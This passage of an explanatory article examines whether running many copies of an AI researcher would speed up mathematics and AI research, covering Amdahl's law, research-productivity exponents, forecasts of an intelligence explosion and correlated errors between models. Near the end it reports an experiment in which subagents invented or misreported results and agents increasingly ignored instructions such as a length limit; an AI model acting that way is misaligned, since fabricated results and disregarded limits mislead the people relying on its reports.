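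The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the first part of the problem needed more of the kind of ability Balaban had, which copies of a sufficiently good model could provide. Witten does not think any comparable earlier work exists for the mass gap, and he guesses that a proof is still "pretty far off".

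## Which limits on human crowds would also bind many AI researchers?

A company whose AI model had Balaban's ability could run ten or ten thousand copies of it. Some of the limits on human projects would not apply to the copies, but others would, and copying could make one limit worse.

| Limit on human projects | Likely effect on many copies of one AI model |
|---|---|
| Worries about credit and public mistakes | Mostly absent inside one company |
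| Tiredness and lack of time | Smaller, though agents can lose track of a long task |
| Slow reading | Smaller, but reading still uses computing power |
| Serial steps | Still there, although copies may think faster |
| Combining everyone's work | Still there, though probably cheaper |
| Checking results that have no formal proof | Still there |
| Too few different ideas | Probably worse |

### What copies may escape

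Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI researchers may be much easier to organize than people. New copies can start with identical training and background information and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell also presumes that they won't leave to found a rival company. Copies have no careers to protect, but the companies that own them still care about credit, as the Navier-Stokes dispute showed.

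Keeping many AI researchers informed of each other's work takes a lot of reading, even if they read fast. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier-Stokes. If 10,000 agents had each read all of it, they would have read 10,000 times as much as they wrote. OpenAI's researchers avoided this by dividing the agents into groups and passing on selected insights, so somebody still had to decide what was worth passing on. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together once AI systems replace people, but he does not expect the number to become unlimited.

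### Serial steps

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can achieve when part of a job is serial. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

If 10% of the work is serial, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish about 9.2 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the job more than ten times as fast, because the serial tenth still takes the same amount of time.

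The law limits how much adding workers can speed up a project, but faster workers can also shorten the serial part. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, of which 90 are divisible work, five are serial thinking and five are spent waiting for an experiment. With unlimited helpers, it would take ten days. If everyone also thought 30 times as fast, it would take just over five days, nearly all of them spent waiting.

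Much of AI research involves this kind of waiting, because the computations in a training run depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but Trammell points out that only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each run. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

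The share of a job that must be done in sequence can sometimes be reduced. In the PFR project, participants could prove the final theorem before the lemmas because the paper had already stated every lemma. Likewise, an accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents among them.

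### The research production function

Economists who model research usually write the rate of progress as

dA/dt = δL^λA^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but has less effect if λ is below 1, because added researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, for example, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times as fast.

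| λ | Progress with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 times as fast | 631 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 251 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

The other exponent, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, each further doubling of A takes more research than the last. As an example, EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

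Forecasts of AI progress depend on λ, but its value is largely a guess. The research organization Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the value. Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress uses 0.7 by default. Lowering λ to 0.1 in that model delays full automation by five years under its best-guess settings and by two years under its aggressive ones, according to the forum discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, assumes only that λ is at most 1.

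History does not settle the matter, because it mainly reveals a combination of the two exponents. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the formula implies that

(growth of A)/(growth of L) = λ/(1 − φ).

Forethought starts from an estimate for computer vision in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. This ratio fits both λ = 0.7 with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.35 with φ = 0.75. A sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress 25 times as fast in the first case but only five times as fast in the second.

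Polymath logs cannot provide the missing number either, because they count posts, which are a poor measure of progress. If every post were an equal step forward, the exponent of 1.46 that Gargiulo and colleagues found would put λ above 1. The bound on prime gaps does measure progress, but nobody knows how to compare a fall from 60 million to 390,000 with one from 5,000 to 4,680. Counting researchers, L, is just as difficult, since Tao and someone who posted once would each count as one.

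The problem also becomes harder or easier as the work goes on. Suppose a project's participants double from one month to the next while its progress falls by half. If λ is 1, the remaining work must have become four times as hard, and if λ is 0, it must have become twice as hard. The project's log is consistent with both explanations, and good news also attracts visitors, which makes λ even harder to estimate.

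Trammell suggests an experiment that would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work. He says the question has barely been studied.

### How much would a large AI population speed up research?

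Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Better software would let them run still more on the same chips. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort grows. If so, this feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating, even without new hardware.

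Forethought recognizes that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training a new model can take months. It considers these serious obstacles but thinks researchers could get around them, since better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

The organization's later paper models the effect of replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It attributes half of software progress to researchers and half to computing power for experiments, so the 30-fold increase in numbers multiplies the rate of progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. The 0.6 doesn't apply to the 30-fold increase in speed, because faster thinking causes no duplication, so that increase multiplies the rate by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times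 as fast. By the same formula, replacing each researcher with 900 AI systems working at human speed would make progress only 7.7 times as fast.

After considering other methods, Forethought chooses a median initial speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. It estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, though it describes the inputs as partly guesswork. The forecast change is very large, but multiplying the number of copies contributes less to it than multiplying their speed by the same factor.

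Trammell objects that in such models enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by 3.2 doubles the rate of progress, however many there already are. He thinks that today's tools limit how many researchers can work usefully at once, and that the effect of automation depends on how quickly better tools raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion in technology still happens, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, so he disagrees with the more confident forecasters mainly about its timing and the evidence for it.

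Others worry more about the supply of computing power for experiments. If ten times as many researchers share the same chips, each has a tenth as much computing power. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers thought this cut would slow their own progress by 40%. On that estimate, the larger group would make six times as much progress, before accounting for duplicated work. But these are opinions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

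Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They stress that the data are very uncertain and that the figure has been rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

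*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a sceptical view that current systems lack research taste (the ability to choose problems that will turn out to matter) and that models get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal. The survey adds that none of these results limits what AI can do under human direction. If the sceptics are right about taste, a company could still speed up research greatly by having its own experts choose the problems, but those experts would be a bottleneck that more copies of the AI could not relieve.

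### Copies that make the same mistakes

Lorge and Solomon's formulas assume that group members fail independently, but copies of one model are unlikely to do so. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of today's systems. He argues that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

Measurements so far mostly compare different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs chose the same one about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models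 made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs.

This measure doesn't account for how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does, by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions, including ten that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to six of those ten. They agree 60% of the time by Kim and colleagues' measure, but only 20% (6 of 30) by the other. Only one model is wrong on 20 of those 30 questions, so a second model could often help.

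In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of just over 12,000 questions. If each model had failed 70% of the questions independently, the expected number failed by all 37 would have been about 0.02. Adding a 38th model of the same kind would probably not have helped much with those 160. But on seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and in some cases they agreed because the test was flawed. Agreement among models can therefore also be a sign that they are right.

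Shared errors matter for checking as well as for finding ideas. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited various jobs, then compared the ratings with those of a person. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. When n equally reliable raters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their ratings is worth as much as having

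n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ = 0.65, 20 models are worth 1.5 independent raters, and a million are worth hardly any more. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake by the human rater shows up as an error by every model. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated weaker models, since it marked their answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

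People share blind spots too, so these figures do not show that AI systems are worse. A study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared the two directly and found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. Copies of a single model may be even more alike, but they are not identical. Astra, for example, produced three distinct arguments for Erdős problem 74. Trammell thinks companies could eventually train copies to be more varied than a human team.

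### Tao's case for broad mathematics

Tao's plans for AI in mathematics depend more on reliable checking than on variety among the models. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he argues that mathematicians have always had to do every part of a project themselves, from framing the problem to writing up the proof. With AI and formal verification, people could specialize, and software could supply the skills a team lacked. Large teams could then pursue research that is broader but shallower than what one mathematician does over many years. The Decoder calls this Tao's vision of "industrial mathematics".

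Tao says the amount of automation people can usefully employ is roughly proportional to how strict their checking is, and that automation beyond that point produces slop. An AI system that suggested strategies without testing them would leave people with a flood of ideas to sort through. The Equational Theories Project had strict enough checking because Lean verified every answer. Tao still expects people to be essential because AI abilities are uneven, and people can contribute, for example, an inspired guess from a handful of observations.

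In science, reliable checking can take much longer. In *Terence Tao*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who tried many ideas about the planets before finding his laws. Kepler could discard the bad ones because Tycho Brahe had spent decades making observations ten times as precise as any before. Even good data may not identify the better theory at once. Patel points out that Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's. A large population of researchers that kept only the most accurate models would have rejected it.

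### From mathematics to AI research

The proof assistant Lean can check a mathematical proof, but testing a proposed training method means training models with it, which takes chips and time, and then judging whether the results would hold for a larger model. Expert judgement is a weak substitute for a proof assistant. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

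AI research is easier than mathematics in one respect, because partial results are useful. A change that makes training 5% cheaper is valuable by itself, unlike an incomplete proof, and often works alongside other changes. Many copies of an AI can try different changes and keep whatever improves the score. AI agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind, such as optimizing the training of a small language model.

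The gains from such tasks can run out if other parts of the work don't improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one nearly free, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to costs instead of time. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could spurt and then stall until AI can also improve the remaining parts.

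Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no simple score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

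The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started over. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

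These failures had little to do with a shortage of labour, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could create subagents with no information about the failed approaches, but rarely used them to start again. Other subagents and outside AI tools reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not tire, but they increasingly ignored instructions as the days passed, including the limit on the paper's length.

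Coordination did help with simpler mistakes. Five times, a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a setup that directed several agents at once, the model again produced no new contribution. This time it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

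More copies might still have helped. A company could start 50 agents on 50 different approaches and forbid them from switching early, which would deal with their habit of settling too soon. Somebody would then have to recognize the best result. The AI reviewers consistently rejected the papers, which suggests they might be able to do this, but both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether they would have recognized a good one. Another reason for caution is that models from two companies failed in similar ways.

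The experiment has several weaknesses. It had only five runs, including pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, and the original authors had spent months on theirs. Several members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra, which solved Erdős problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

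Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research of this kind and how much is improving a well-defined score. If most of it is improving scores, many copies of an AI could speed up AI research considerably while remaining poor at open-ended research. If progress depends on occasional new approaches, the copies would face a problem more like Polymath5's, made harder because testing each idea takes chips and time.
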